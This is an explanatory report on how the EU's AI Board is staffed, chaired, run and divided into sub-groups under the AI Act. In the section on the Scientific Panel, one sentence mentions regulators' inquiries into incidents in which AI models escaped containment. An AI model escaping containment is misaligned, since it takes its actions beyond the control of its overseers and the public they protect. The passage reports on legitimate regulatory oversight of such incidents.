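# Leadership of the European Artificial Intelligence Board under the EU AI Act

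## Who sits on the Board and how they are appointed

The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each of the 27 European Union member states. It advises the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and the member states on how to apply the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Board first met on 10 September 2024 and held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's page about it. One of the representatives chairs the Board. Through 2026, the Chair came from the member state holding the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. From 2027, the Board will elect a Chair for two years.

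The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some AI practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and obliges companies to tell people when certain content or conversations come from a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which developers build into many products.

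The European Commission and the member states share enforcement of the Act. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems in use or on sale comply with the Act, and a notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The AI Office and the national authorities enforce the Act from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page.

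Twenty-seven member states can easily interpret the same text differently, and a company that sells the same system in all of them would then face different demands and fines. At the Board's third meeting, on 24 March 2025, several representatives stressed the need for a uniform interpretation across the EU, and members also wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties, according to the minutes (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025). They also mentioned tight resources and difficulty finding technical experts, which gives authorities a practical reason to share what they learn.

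### The founding meetings

On 19 June 2024, before the AI Act was in force, the Commission hosted a session with delegates from every member state. Akin's *EU Commission Host First High-Level Meeting of the New EU AI Board* (2024), a law firm's note, counts this as the Board's first high-level meeting, but the Board did not yet legally exist, and the Commission treats the session as preparatory. A HealthManagement.org report, *Commission Hosts High-Level Meeting to Propel EU's AI Act Implementation*, lists the organisational items on the agenda: the Board's mandate, how to select a Chair, how to take decisions and whether to create sub-groups.

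The representatives adopted the Board's rules of procedure at its first formal meeting, in Brussels on 10 September. The Commission has no seat on the Board, although its press release for that day, *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024), loosely describes the Board as made up of high-level representatives "from the Commission and all EU Member States".

### One seat per state

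Article 65 of the Act governs membership of the Board. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 65* page, includes the amendments of July 2026. Each member state designates one representative for a three-year term, which it may renew once, so no one can serve more than six years. Representatives designated in time for the first meeting finish their first term in 2027. The state alone chooses its representative. Article 65 prescribes no selection procedure, rank or background in AI, and it gives neither the Commission nor the other states a veto. It also has no rule on replacing a representative mid-term, although civil servants often change jobs.

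The Act requires each representative to have "the relevant competences and powers" in their own state to contribute actively to the Board's tasks. They must also have the authority to promote consistency and coordination among the national bodies that apply the Act, and to collect data and information from them for the Board's work. This second condition is harder to meet because the representative need not work for any of those bodies. An official in an economy ministry, for example, may have to obtain figures from a product-safety regulator that answers to a different minister.

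The representative is also the state's single contact point for the Board. A state may also make the representative the contact point for stakeholders such as companies and civil-society groups, but only "where appropriate".

The Board can fairly be seen as a meeting of governments rather than of independent members, because each representative votes on behalf of a member state. Article 65 requires the Board to organise itself so as to safeguard its objectivity and impartiality, and its rules of procedure describe it as "an independent advisory group" (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024). Those rules require outside experts and private observers to declare any interest that could compromise their independence, but they exempt people who represent public authorities.

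### Alternates and delegations

The 2024 rules fill in details that the Act leaves open. They describe the members as "high-level representatives", a phrase absent from Article 65, and let each state appoint one alternate, who can attend and vote in the representative's place. The alternate matters because the Board may meet at only a few weeks' notice, and a state whose representative fell ill would otherwise lose its vote at that meeting.

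Representatives may also bring non-voting national experts, whose names and functions they must send to the AI Office at least five days before the meeting. The AI Office can cap a delegation at two people for in-person meetings, and the limit is four for online or hybrid meetings. Each delegation must include the representative or the alternate. The AI Office can accept more people on a reasoned request. Participants receive no fee, and the Commission reimburses travel only in exceptional cases, for at most one person per state.

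These arrangements may change. On 18 November 2026 the Board endorsed new rules of procedure, which will apply from its next meeting, expected in early March 2027. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes only one change, which concerns the Chair, so it is not yet clear whether alternates will keep their present role.

### Ministry officials or regulators

The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the Board's first formal meeting, on 10 September, shows that 18 of the 27 delegations included a body called a ministry. Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and the Netherlands sent their economy or enterprise ministries. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Poland and Slovenia sent ministries with digital policy in their titles, while Finland and Sweden sent their finance ministries. Belgium, Croatia and France sent other parts of central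 government, as did Austria, whose delegation included both the Federal Chancellery and the University of Graz.

The remaining countries (Denmark, Italy, Portugal, Romania and Spain) sent agencies and no ministries. Most were digital government agencies. Spain sent its AI Supervision Agency, the only body on the list with AI supervision in its name.

The list reflects an early stage, though. Six months later the Commission was still surveying the states about their "tentative planning" for national governance, so many had probably not yet decided which regulator would enforce the Act, and a ministry was the obvious body to send. By November 2026 states were reporting to the Board on the market surveillance authorities they had appointed, so some seats may have passed to regulators by then. The list also doesn't show which person in a mixed delegation held the vote.

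The 2024 rules require the members' names to appear in the Commission's public register of expert groups, where the Board is group 3966. Under a different rule, attendance lists identify the authorities present and may name an individual only if that person has freely given specific consent. The September 2024 list names no one. The March 2025 minutes identify participants only by country code, including the Chair, who appears as "PL" for Poland. Romania's code is missing, without explanation. These two documents show which countries attended, and sometimes which ministry, but not who represented them.

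The Commission named Jean Carberry of Ireland as Chair of the Board in November 2026. The Act requires the Chair to be one of the member states' representatives, so she is one of them. According to the Government of Ireland's *Jean Carberry*, an official biography, she is an Assistant Secretary, a senior civil-service grade, in charge of a division for digital, EU and climate programmes. She leads on Ireland's positions on AI policy and regulation for enterprise, and on policy to help businesses adopt AI. She is a policy official rather than a regulator, which fits the pattern of 2024.

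### Those who attend without a vote

Under Article 65, two bodies take part in the Board's meetings without a vote. The AI Office attends every meeting and provides the Board's secretariat. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes part as an observer.

The 2024 rules add Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as observers. These countries are outside the EU but belong to its single market through the European Economic Area. Observers can join the discussion and offer expertise. In December 2024, for example, Norway presented its work on AI literacy alongside Austria, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024). The Chair may exclude observers from particular items or from the whole meeting if members ask before they adopt the agenda. The observers then receive minutes with those items removed.

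The AI Office may grant a candidate country observer status if the EU has an interest in that country's involvement and the Commission's services and the Board agree. Ukraine was the first candidate country to become an observer. It made a bilateral request in March 2025 and attended its first meeting on 24 October that year, with a delegation from its digital ministry, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025). The delegation reported on plans to adopt rules modelled on the AI Act and asked for help in building regulatory institutions. Moldova followed in 2026. The Cypriot presidency announced Moldova's observer status at the Board's eighth meeting, in June, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. Moldova first attended on 17 September, according to The Watcher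 Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).

By March 2025, the secretariats of the European Parliament's committees on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) had asked to become observers on the full Board. The two committees had jointly handled the AI Act in Parliament. At the meeting of 24 March, the representatives discussed the request and deferred it for further analysis. At the same meeting, they agreed by consensus to admit the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators as an observer, but only to the sub-group on regulatory sandboxes, the supervised schemes in which companies can test AI systems.

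It is unclear how the Board eventually answered. The Commission's page on the Board mentions no observer from Parliament, but it also omits Ukraine and Moldova, so the omission proves little. The rules would allow the Board to agree, since they let public entities observe single meetings or attend for a fixed period. Observing would give Parliament's staff real access, because the discussions are confidential and, under a practice agreed at that same March meeting, the minutes record a member's position only if the member asks.

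The Board can also invite other authorities or experts case by case, when an item concerns them. They may supply expertise but may not help formulate the Board's positions.

### The AI Office, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The AI Office is the Board's closest partner because it provides the secretariat and enforces the rules on general-purpose AI that the Board advises on. Lucilla Sioli was the Office's director at the time of the preparatory meeting in June 2024.

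Two expert bodies joined the structure on 1 June 2026, when the Commission appointed their members for two-year terms. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities, chiefly on general-purpose AI and its systemic risks (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Members may not work for AI providers during their term. The Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose model.

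Accounts differ on how much the Board helped set up the Panel. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, the Commission and the Board choose the experts together. The European Commission's (2025) call for candidates mentions consulting the Board on the number of experts, and the Commission made the appointments in June 2026. Since then, the Panel has worked mainly with the AI Office. In autumn 2026 it contributed questions to the Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

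The Advisory Forum is larger and represents interests as well as expertise. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that it has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry. EU agencies such as the Agency for Fundamental Rights have permanent places. The Forum advises both the Commission and the Board, and the Board's sub-groups may invite its representatives as observers. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members elected two co-chairs for two-year terms on 16 November 2026. They are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, who represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos (also printed as Catarina Santos Nunes) of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, who represents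 the commercial members.

At that meeting, Carberry spoke to the Forum about the Board's work. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera explained their work at the Board's meeting.

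## How the chair is chosen and who has held the post

Ireland chairs the Board in the second half of 2026 through Jean Carberry, who works in its Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Ireland got the post by rotation, as did the four states before it, but the next Chair will be elected.

### What the Act settles

Article 65 of the AI Act requires the Chair to be a member state's representative, so neither a Commission official nor an outside expert can hold the post. The article leaves the selection process, the length of the term and the Chair's tasks to the rules of procedure, which the representatives adopt by a two-thirds majority. That is 18 of the 27 states, so any ten can block a change to how the Chair is selected.

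The Chair is legally a person, but in practice the post has belonged to a state, and the European Commission's page on the Board still describes the Board as chaired by "one of the EU Member States". The difference mattered little while the post rotated every six months, because a government could send a different official and keep its turn. It will matter more with an elected Chair, who could change jobs halfway through a two-year term.

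### The rotation of 2024

The rules that the European Artificial Intelligence Board adopted at its first meeting named Hungary, Poland and Denmark to chair it in that order, for half a year each. Terms were to start on 1 January or 1 July, and the arrangement expired on 31 December 2025. The order and dates match those of the Council presidency, although the clause doesn't mention it.

The states treated this as a stopgap. Kroet wrote in *Commission brings medical, toys rules in line with AI Act*, a Euronews report based on a meeting document, that the chair would follow the Council presidency "until a solution to ensure the stability of the presidency is found". The rules also required the Board to decide by 1 January 2026 how to select its Chair and for how long, and to amend the rules to match.

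A week before the first meeting, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board's procedures, structure*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that national representatives had significantly amended the draft to try to reduce the Commission's influence. It is unclear whether they changed the clause on the Chair, but concern about the Commission's influence returned a year later, when the Board discussed the permanent arrangement.

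Hungary's formal term as the first chair began at the Board's second meeting, on 10 December 2024, because the rules started the first chairmanship at the meeting after the one that adopted them. The term lasted three weeks and covered only that meeting. However, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary chairs European AI Board*, the National Economy Ministry announced that Hungary had taken over the chair and would keep it during its Council presidency, until the end of 2024.

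It is unclear who presided over the meeting on 10 September 2024. The European Commission hosted it, and its press release mentions no Chair. A Commission official may have run the session until the rules were in place, or Hungary may have done so informally. Kroet dates the meeting to 9 September instead.

Hungary's representative was Szabolcs Szolnoki, the ministry's state secretary for technology. The European Commission reported that the Hungarian representative chaired the December meeting, so the chair was presumably Szolnoki, though an alternate may have stood in.

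### The missed deadline

Work on a permanent method of choosing the chair began under Poland. At the meeting of 24 March 2025, one representative proposed a new sub-group to review the rules of procedure. Several others supported the proposal and the Board agreed by consensus, according to the European Commission's minutes, which do not identify the representative's state. The 2024 rules already required a review, but only two years after their adoption, in September 2026, well past the deadline for settling the chair.

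Six months later, on 29 September, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators' body set to change leadership structure to elected head* that an elected head would lead the Board from early 2026.

In October, *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described an Austrian proposal for a major overhaul of the rules. Austria wanted to clarify the AI Office's role, reform the procedures for meetings and decisions, and redefine relations with the working groups. Together, these changes could shift influence from the Commission to an elected Chair. Bertuzzi could not tell how much support the plan had. Senior national officials were due to discuss it on 24 October, the date of the Board's fifth meeting.

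By late November, the states had failed to agree on how to approach the changes in time for the 4 December meeting, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*. The Board was instead to decide at that meeting whether to extend the rotation by six months, which would give Cyprus the chair.

The Austrian plan may help explain the delay. A state could easily favour an elected Chair but object to weakening the AI Office, and once both questions were in the same package, agreement on the first was not enough. The two-thirds threshold would have made the package harder to pass. But Bertuzzi does not report which states held out or why, so this is only a plausible reading.

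The extension evidently went through. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), the Board met on 20 March "under the chairmanship of the Cypriot Presidency of the EU".

It is less clear how the chair then passed to Ireland. The extension that Bertuzzi described ended in June 2026, and Ireland was in the chair by September. Either the Board extended the rotation a second time, or its December decision was broader than expected. The Commission's short report on the March meeting mentions no such decision. It is also unclear whether the Board amended its rules for either state, as the 2024 text seems to require, or agreed to continue without doing so. That text has no provision for a missed deadline.

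The Board's organisation and governance were on the agenda again on 17 September 2026, according to The Watcher Post. The Board endorsed the new rules two months later, ten and a half months after its deadline.

### Chairs by meeting

Five states have held the chair since the Board began. The dates below come from the Commission's page on the Board. Where no account of a meeting identifies the chairing state, the table lists the state whose turn it was in the rotation.

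| Meeting | Date | Chairing state | Person | Basis for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 September 2024 | Not documented | Not documented | Hungary's formal term had not begun |
| 2 | 10 December 2024 | Hungary | Probably Szabolcs Szolnoki | European Commission |
| 3 | 24 March 2025 | Poland | Not named | European Commission |
| 4 | 30 June 2025 | Poland | Not named | Rotation in the 2024 rules |
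| 5 | 24 October 2025 | Denmark | Not named | Rotation in the 2024 rules |
| 6 | 4 December 2025 | Denmark | Not named | Rotation in the 2024 rules |
| 7 | 20 March 2026 | Cyprus | Not named | European Commission |
| 8 | 11 June 2026 | Cyprus | Not named | Extended rotation |
| 9 | 17 September 2026 | Ireland | Probably Jean Carberry | The Watcher Post |
| 10 | 18 November 2026 | Ireland | Jean Carberry | European Commission |

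The fourth meeting fell on the last day of Poland's term. A day later, Denmark would have chaired it.

The column of names has gaps because the Commission, when it reports on Board meetings, usually names the country or presidency that chaired rather than the person. It describes even the tenth meeting as chaired by the Irish presidency. Carberry's name is known because the Commission listed the people who spoke to the Advisory Forum two days earlier. There is no such mention of the officials who chaired for Poland, Denmark and Cyprus.

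### The rules endorsed in November 2026

The European Commission's announcement of 20 November describes the elected Chair as one of several notable changes but doesn't list the others, so it is not known how much of the Austrian plan was kept. The announcement also gives no vote count.

The text of the new rules does not appear to be public yet. Aubard (2026), in *AI Act*, a report for a French technology site, noted that the Commission had not named the next Chair. Neither that report nor *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives further details on who may stand, what majority a candidate needs, whether a Chair can seek a second term or whether there will be a vice-chair.

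Under the Act, only the 27 representatives can be candidates, which seems to exclude their alternates, since alternates exist only under the Board's own rules. The majority needed to win is not settled. If the Board applied the simple majority that the 2024 rules set for formal votes on its documents, a winner would need 14 votes, but a contest with three or four candidates might require several rounds. Neither the Act nor the 2024 rules provide for a vice-chair, so that post would be new.

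The representatives' own three-year terms are a further complication. If the Board elected a Chair in March 2027 whose state had designated them in September 2024, their government would have to renew them after six months for them to finish the term as Chair. A government could therefore end a chairmanship that the other 26 states had voted for by choosing a new representative. The same person could not complete a second term as Chair, because it would run to March 2031 and they would reach the six-year limit in September 2030. Representatives who joined the Board later have more time before they need renewal or reach the limit.

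Ireland's Council presidency ends on 31 December 2026, about two months before the Board's next meeting in March, and the Commission's announcement does not specify who will chair the Board in between. Lithuania takes over the presidency on 1 January, so it would hold the chair until the meeting if the rotation were extended again. The Board could also ask Carberry to stay on, or it could leave the post empty until it meets. An election at the March meeting seems likely, but the announcement does not include a date for one, and someone would have to preside during the vote.

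### Rotation or election

The best-documented argument for change is that it would give the Board more continuity. This was the reason given in the meeting document that Kroet saw in 2024, before the rotation began, and the Board's record since then supports it. No state has formally chaired more than two meetings. The review of the rules began under Poland, stalled under Denmark, continued through Cyprus's term and ended under Ireland. Hungary said when it took the chair that it would apply the Act in a way that helped small and medium-sized businesses compete, but it had only one meeting before its term ended.

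Short terms also tend to favour the Commission over the states, because its AI Office staff keep their knowledge of the files while the Chair changes twice a year. A two-year term gives a Chair time to catch up, which fits with the Austrian plan to pair an elected Chair with a smaller role for the Commission. A longer term alone would probably shift influence only a little.

The two-year term also suits the Board's partners, because under the rotation the Advisory Forum's new co-chairs would have dealt with at least four Board chairs during their terms.

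Rotation treats states more equally. It gives Cyprus the same turn as Germany, and no government has to campaign for it. A full cycle of 27 states takes thirteen and a half years. Two-year terms would produce about seven Chairs in that time, leaving about 20 states without a turn. But the equality rotation offers is fairly limited. Each state would chair only about two meetings per cycle, and because membership is limited to six years, most representatives would never chair the Board.

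A state that holds the Council presidency is already at its busiest, as Carberry's duties illustrate. Her official Government of Ireland biography lists planning her department's part in the 2026 presidency and coordinating Ireland's position in the Competitiveness Council, where ministers deal with industry and the single market, as well as her work on AI. An international AI summit on 14 October, part of the presidency programme, fell between the two Board meetings of the Irish term. In June Ireland's human rights body, IHREC, wrote to Carberry about the summit programme and complained that a letter sent in April had gone unanswered (*Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme*, 2026).

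An elected Chair would usually come from a state that is not also running the Council presidency, but would serve for two years instead of six months. The Board met four times a year in 2025 and 2026, so a full term would include about eight meetings. If the work stays unpaid, the Chair's ministry would have to cover the cost, and small administrations may hesitate to put someone forward.

Rotation keeps the Board close to the Council's agenda. In March 2026, Cyprus was chairing the Board while leading the Council's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment to the Act that took effect that July. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March, and a week later the Cypriot presidency briefed the Board on the talks. An elected Chair may not have first-hand knowledge of the talks, but the presidency state always has a representative on the Board who can give the same briefing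 as an ordinary member.

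## How the Board sets its agenda, votes and divides its work

The Chair presides over the Board's meetings, but the AI Office convenes them, drafts the agenda and writes the minutes. This division comes from the rules of procedure that the representatives adopted on 10 September 2024. Those rules, which also set the deadlines and majorities below, remain in force in December 2026. The Board's new rules will replace them at its next meeting, expected in March 2027.

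### An opinion from invitation to minutes

The Board can issue opinions at the Commission's request, for example on draft guidelines, or on its own initiative. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the subjects can include enforcement, technical specifications and existing standards.

The AI Office convenes the meeting in consultation with the Chair. It must announce the date 30 calendar days ahead for an in-person meeting, and normally ten days ahead for a virtual one. The draft agenda goes out with the invitation and should identify the documents on which the Board will vote.

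Any member can suggest another item, and the AI Office and the Chair must consider it. If at least three states make a reasoned request, the AI Office "should" add the item, which is weaker than the "shall" the rules use for most duties. However, the representatives adopt the agenda themselves at the start of the meeting and can change it then, though nobody will have had papers on an item added that late.

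The AI Office must send the papers at least seven calendar days before the meeting, or three days in urgent cases if the Chair approves in advance. A representative may therefore have a week or less to collect the views of several ministries and regulators at home. At the meeting of 24 March 2025, several members called for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, according to the European Commission's minutes. They were discussing the AI Office's guidelines and the code of practice for general-purpose AI, so their complaint went beyond the seven-day rule.

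Members can make statements on a draft opinion before any vote. If nobody objects, the Chair can then declare it adopted by consensus. The Chair must call a formal vote if any member insists on one. The March 2025 minutes record five decisions by consensus and no formal vote.

After a meeting, the AI Office has ten days to circulate a list of action points and 30 days to provide the minutes, which it drafts under the Chair's responsibility. The minutes of the 24 March 2025 meeting are dated 23 April, the thirtieth day. Members then have seven days to object. As written, the clause on objections treats minutes as accepted if members have sent objections, so it seems to be missing a "not".

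### What the Chair controls

The table shows how the 2024 rules divide the main steps.

| Step | AI Office | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a meeting | Convenes it | Gives views on the date and can require a meeting |
| Agenda | Writes the draft | Gives views on the draft |
| Papers | Sends them | Approves or refuses a shorter deadline |
| Decisions at a meeting | Attends without a vote | Declares consensus or calls a vote |
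| Written votes | Proposes them with the Chair, sends the text and sets the deadline | Proposes them with the AI Office |
| Minutes | Drafts and publishes them | Takes responsibility for the draft |
| Sub-groups | Proposes their terms of reference, chairs them and supplies the secretariat | Gives views on the terms of reference |

In most of these steps, the AI Office must consult the Chair but does not need the Chair's agreement. The Chair's clearest veto is over late papers. The Chair may also have a veto over written votes, because the rules allow "the Chair and the AI Office" to propose them. If the two must act jointly, the Chair can insist on a meeting by declining to join the proposal. If either can act alone, the AI Office can start a written vote without the Chair.

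The 2024 rules also loosen the AI Act's requirement for convening meetings. In the European Commission's text of Article 65, the AI Office convenes meetings "upon request of the Chair". One article of the rules repeats that phrase, but the next lets the AI Office convene a meeting after only consulting the Chair. This probably matters little in practice, since the Chair or any 14 members can always get a meeting.

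The Chair votes as the representative of a state and has no casting vote.

### Votes at a meeting and in writing

Each member state has one vote, whatever its population. An opinion needs a simple majority "of the members of the Board". This wording suggests a majority of all 27 members, or 14 votes, rather than a majority of those present. A change to the rules of procedure needs a two-thirds majority, or 18 votes.

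The rules set no quorum, but the voting threshold has a similar effect. It does not fall when states are absent or abstain, so both work like votes against. Romania, for example, is not listed among the participants in March 2025, but an opinion would still have needed 14 votes from the 26 states present.

In a written procedure, the AI Office sends out the text and sets a deadline of at least five working days. Before that, the Chair and the AI Office may give members at least 14 days to comment, but they can skip this stage. The text still needs 14 votes, except that a state which fails to reply in time counts as agreeing. The same positions can therefore produce opposite results:

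| For | Against | No position | Result at a meeting | Result in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 0 | Adopted | Adopted |
| 13 | 0 | 14 | Rejected | Adopted |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | Rejected | Adopted |
| 0 | 14 | 13 | Rejected | Rejected |

States with no position abstain at the meeting and stay silent in the written procedure. In the third row, the 13 silent states are counted with the one vote in favour, which makes 14, so the text passes. At a meeting, the same text would get only one vote in favour and fail. In theory, a text could pass in writing with no votes in favour if 13 states opposed it and the other 14 stayed silent.

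A state that wants to stay neutral in a written vote therefore has to reply. The rules don't mention written abstentions, but a state that answers "we abstain" has responded, so its answer presumably doesn't count as agreement.

At meetings too, the Board adopts a text by consensus if none of its 27 members objects. If a member asks for a formal vote, the text needs 14 votes to pass.

Fourteen members can also end a written procedure without a result by asking to discuss the matter at a meeting, which the AI Office must then convene as soon as possible. Fourteen votes against would defeat the text anyway, so this right is most useful to states that want changes but don't oppose the whole text. In the third row, the 13 opponents would need only one silent state that wants a discussion, but they may have just five working days to find it.

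Counting silence as agreement makes practical sense because the Board gives advice, and officials with other jobs might otherwise delay an uncontroversial document by forgetting to answer. The rule is harder to defend for a contested text, particularly in the summer.

The Board has probably used written votes for two of its most prominent decisions. According to the European Commission's page on the Board, the Commission and the Board confirmed that the code of practice on general-purpose AI was adequate on 1 August 2025, and did the same for the code on AI-generated content on 9 July 2026. Both dates fall between listed Board meetings, which were held on 30 June and 24 October 2025, and on 11 June and 17 September 2026. The page does not give the voting method or the number of replies.

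### The sub-groups

Sub-groups do most of the detailed work. The AI Office proposes a group's terms of reference in consultation with the Chair, and the Board adopts them. Temporary groups must dissolve once they have fulfilled their mandate.

The Board agreed at its first meeting to set up the groups in phases. *Die europäische KI Verordnung*, a set of slides from the German economy ministry, schedules seven groups for 2024, four for 2025 and two for the second half of 2025. The Board has since added at least two more. The Commission's page on the Board doesn't list all the groups, so the list below combines the German slides with the AI Office's letters and the March 2025 minutes. Where those documents give only a group's name, its task is inferred from the name.

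| Sub-group | Start | Task |
|---|---|---|
| AI innovation ecosystem | 2024, phase I | Support for AI development and use |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 2024, phase I | Supervised schemes for testing AI systems |
| Medical devices | 2024, phase I | Overlap between the AI Act and EU law on medical devices and diagnostics |
| Prohibitions | 2024, phase I | AI practices that the Act bans |
| Standards | 2024, phase I | Technical standards for complying with the Act |
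| Steering group on general-purpose AI | 2024, phase I | General-purpose AI models and their code of practice |
| AI definition (ad hoc) | 2024, phase I | What counts as an AI system |
| Other EU legislation | 2025, phase II | Overlap with other EU laws |
| Annex III high-risk AI | 2025, phase II | High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as in employment and education |
| Law enforcement and security | 2025, phase II | AI in policing and security |
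| Financial services | 2025, phase II | AI in the financial sector |
| Review of the rules of procedure | 2025 | Changes to the 2024 rules |
| Market surveillance authorities (standing) | Late 2025, phase III | Cooperation between authorities that check AI systems |
| Notifying authorities (standing) | Late 2025, phase III | Cooperation between authorities that oversee certification bodies |
| Transparency | October 2025 | Guidelines and a code of practice on telling people about AI systems and content |

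Some of the 15 groups may no longer be active. The ad hoc group on the definition of AI has probably finished, since the AI Office was already presenting recent guidelines on that subject in March 2025. The group reviewing the rules may have ended with the Board's decision of November 2026. All six main phase I groups were still active when Portugal's government updated its page *AI Act – Governance Model* on 30 November 2025.

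The same page shows that Portugal draws on seven organisations to cover six groups. ARTE, the agency that holds Portugal's seat on the Board, also sits in the general-purpose AI group. The innovation agency covers two groups and the standards institute covers one. The telecoms regulator and the cybersecurity centre share the seat on prohibitions, and two health bodies share the seat on medical devices. A smaller administration would struggle to match this arrangement.

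Article 65 requires the Board to set up the two standing groups. According to the European Commission's *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups* (2025), a letter of 28 July, each state was to nominate a technical-level member and a substitute for both groups. States had until 2 August to set up their national authorities. The Commission advised those that had not finished to nominate people provisionally from the bodies they expected to choose.

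The market surveillance group has more autonomy than the others. It also serves as the AI Act's "administrative cooperation group", a type of body used under EU product law to coordinate national inspectors. In that role it works independently and can adopt its own recommendations. According to the July letter to states, only market surveillance authorities and the Commission attend such groups, so a ministry official who sits on the Board may not have a seat in this group.

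The European Data Protection Supervisor, by contrast, is a full member of this group but only an observer on the Board, according to *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech Wiewiórowski (2026) gave as Supervisor. It is a full member because it acts as the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions. In September 2026 the Board discussed a possible scheme to second staff from national market surveillance authorities to the Supervisor's office, according to The Watcher Post.

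The Board added the transparency group later. In *Member States' nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, Sioli (2025) told states that the Board had decided to create it as work began on the guidelines and the code. She signed the letter on 3 October, asked for nominations by 15 October and scheduled the first meeting for 23 October. The Board had last met on 30 June, so it made the decision either then or between meetings.

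The AI Office chairs every sub-group under the 2024 rules, including the one for market surveillance authorities. Members may elect a co-chair from among themselves. The Commission's page on the Board lists no co-chairs, so it is unclear how many groups have elected one.

The first sub-groups started work before the Board had approved their mandates. According to the European Commission, they gave the Board an update at the December 2024 meeting where it adopted their terms of reference. The phase II groups were already meeting regularly when the Board adopted their terms of reference in March 2025. The groups had discussed the drafts beforehand, so members had seen them, but rejecting a mandate would have meant stopping work already under way.

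### Did the states reduce the Commission's influence?

Bertuzzi reported from internal documents that states had amended the draft rules to try to reduce the Commission's influence. The earlier draft is not public, so it is impossible to tell which clauses they changed, but an older set of rules offers a rough comparison. Under the Commission's rules for its High-Level Expert Group on AI, an earlier advisory group, a majority of members could also end a written procedure and ask for a meeting. But the Chair could convene that meeting only if DG CONNECT, the Commission department that now contains the AI Office, agreed. The Board's rules require no such agreement and oblige the AI Office to convene the meeting.

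Several other clauses fit Bertuzzi's account. Three states can press for an agenda item, a majority can demand a meeting or a review of the rules, and the AI Office cannot shorten the deadline for papers by itself. But under the adopted text, the Commission still does the drafting and chairs every sub-group. If the states wanted to run the Board themselves, they only partly succeeded. Austria proposed overhauling the rules a year later, which suggests that at least one government shared this view.

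The AI Office probably steers most routine business. It chooses what to propose, often discusses a text in a sub-group that it chairs, and then brings it to a Board that prefers consensus. It also has an interest in the outcome, because the Board advises on guidelines that the Office prepares. On 24 March 2025, for instance, the Office proposed joint work on communication and compliance support, and the Board adopted the proposal by consensus. But the members had already discussed the plan at a technical briefing, so their agreement may well have been genuine.

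Members have more power when they organise to oppose the Office. At the same March meeting, one representative's proposal led to the review of the rules, and members got a separate item on standards added to the next agenda. Fourteen states together can reject any opinion. But most of these checks require a government to find allies quickly, while the AI Office can rely on its permanent staff.

### The European Data Protection Board

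The closest model for a stronger Board is the European Data Protection Board, created by the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. It too decides most matters by a simple majority of its members and needs a two-thirds majority to change its rules. But its members are mainly the heads of independent data protection authorities, and unlike the AI Board, which only advises, it can issue binding decisions when those authorities disagree over a cross-border case.

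The secretariats also differ. The European Data Protection Supervisor provides the data protection board's staff, but the GDPR requires them to work only under the instructions of that board's chair. The AI Act has no equivalent clause, so the staff who write the AI Board's agenda answer to the Commission.

In March 2026, Wiewiórowski told a European Parliament working group that the data protection board has no role in enforcing the AI Act as such, although it was preparing joint guidelines with the Commission on how the Act and the GDPR interact.

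### What the new rules can change

The European Commission's announcement mentions only one change in the November 2026 rules, the election of the Chair. Whatever else the rules change, Article 65 requires the AI Office to remain the secretariat, prepare the agenda and attend without a vote. The two standing sub-groups must also continue, and any further change to the rules will again need 18 votes.

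The Board was free to revise the rest. It could have raised or lowered the 14-vote threshold for opinions, lengthened the seven days for papers, or stopped counting silence as agreement. It could also have let members chair the sub-groups, which would probably shift more day-to-day influence to the states than lengthening the Chair's term would. Until the text is public, it is safest to treat these provisions as certain only up to the March 2027 meeting. A written vote that closes before then would presumably still follow the 2024 rules.

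## What the Board does on general-purpose AI and on applying the Act

The Board advises and coordinates but decides very little. It cannot fine a company, inspect a model or take a product off the market. According to *Article 66 Tasks of the Board*, an online copy of that provision of the AI Act, the Board must "advise and assist the Commission and the Member States" so that they apply the Act consistently and effectively. The article then lists fifteen tasks that the Board "may" carry out.

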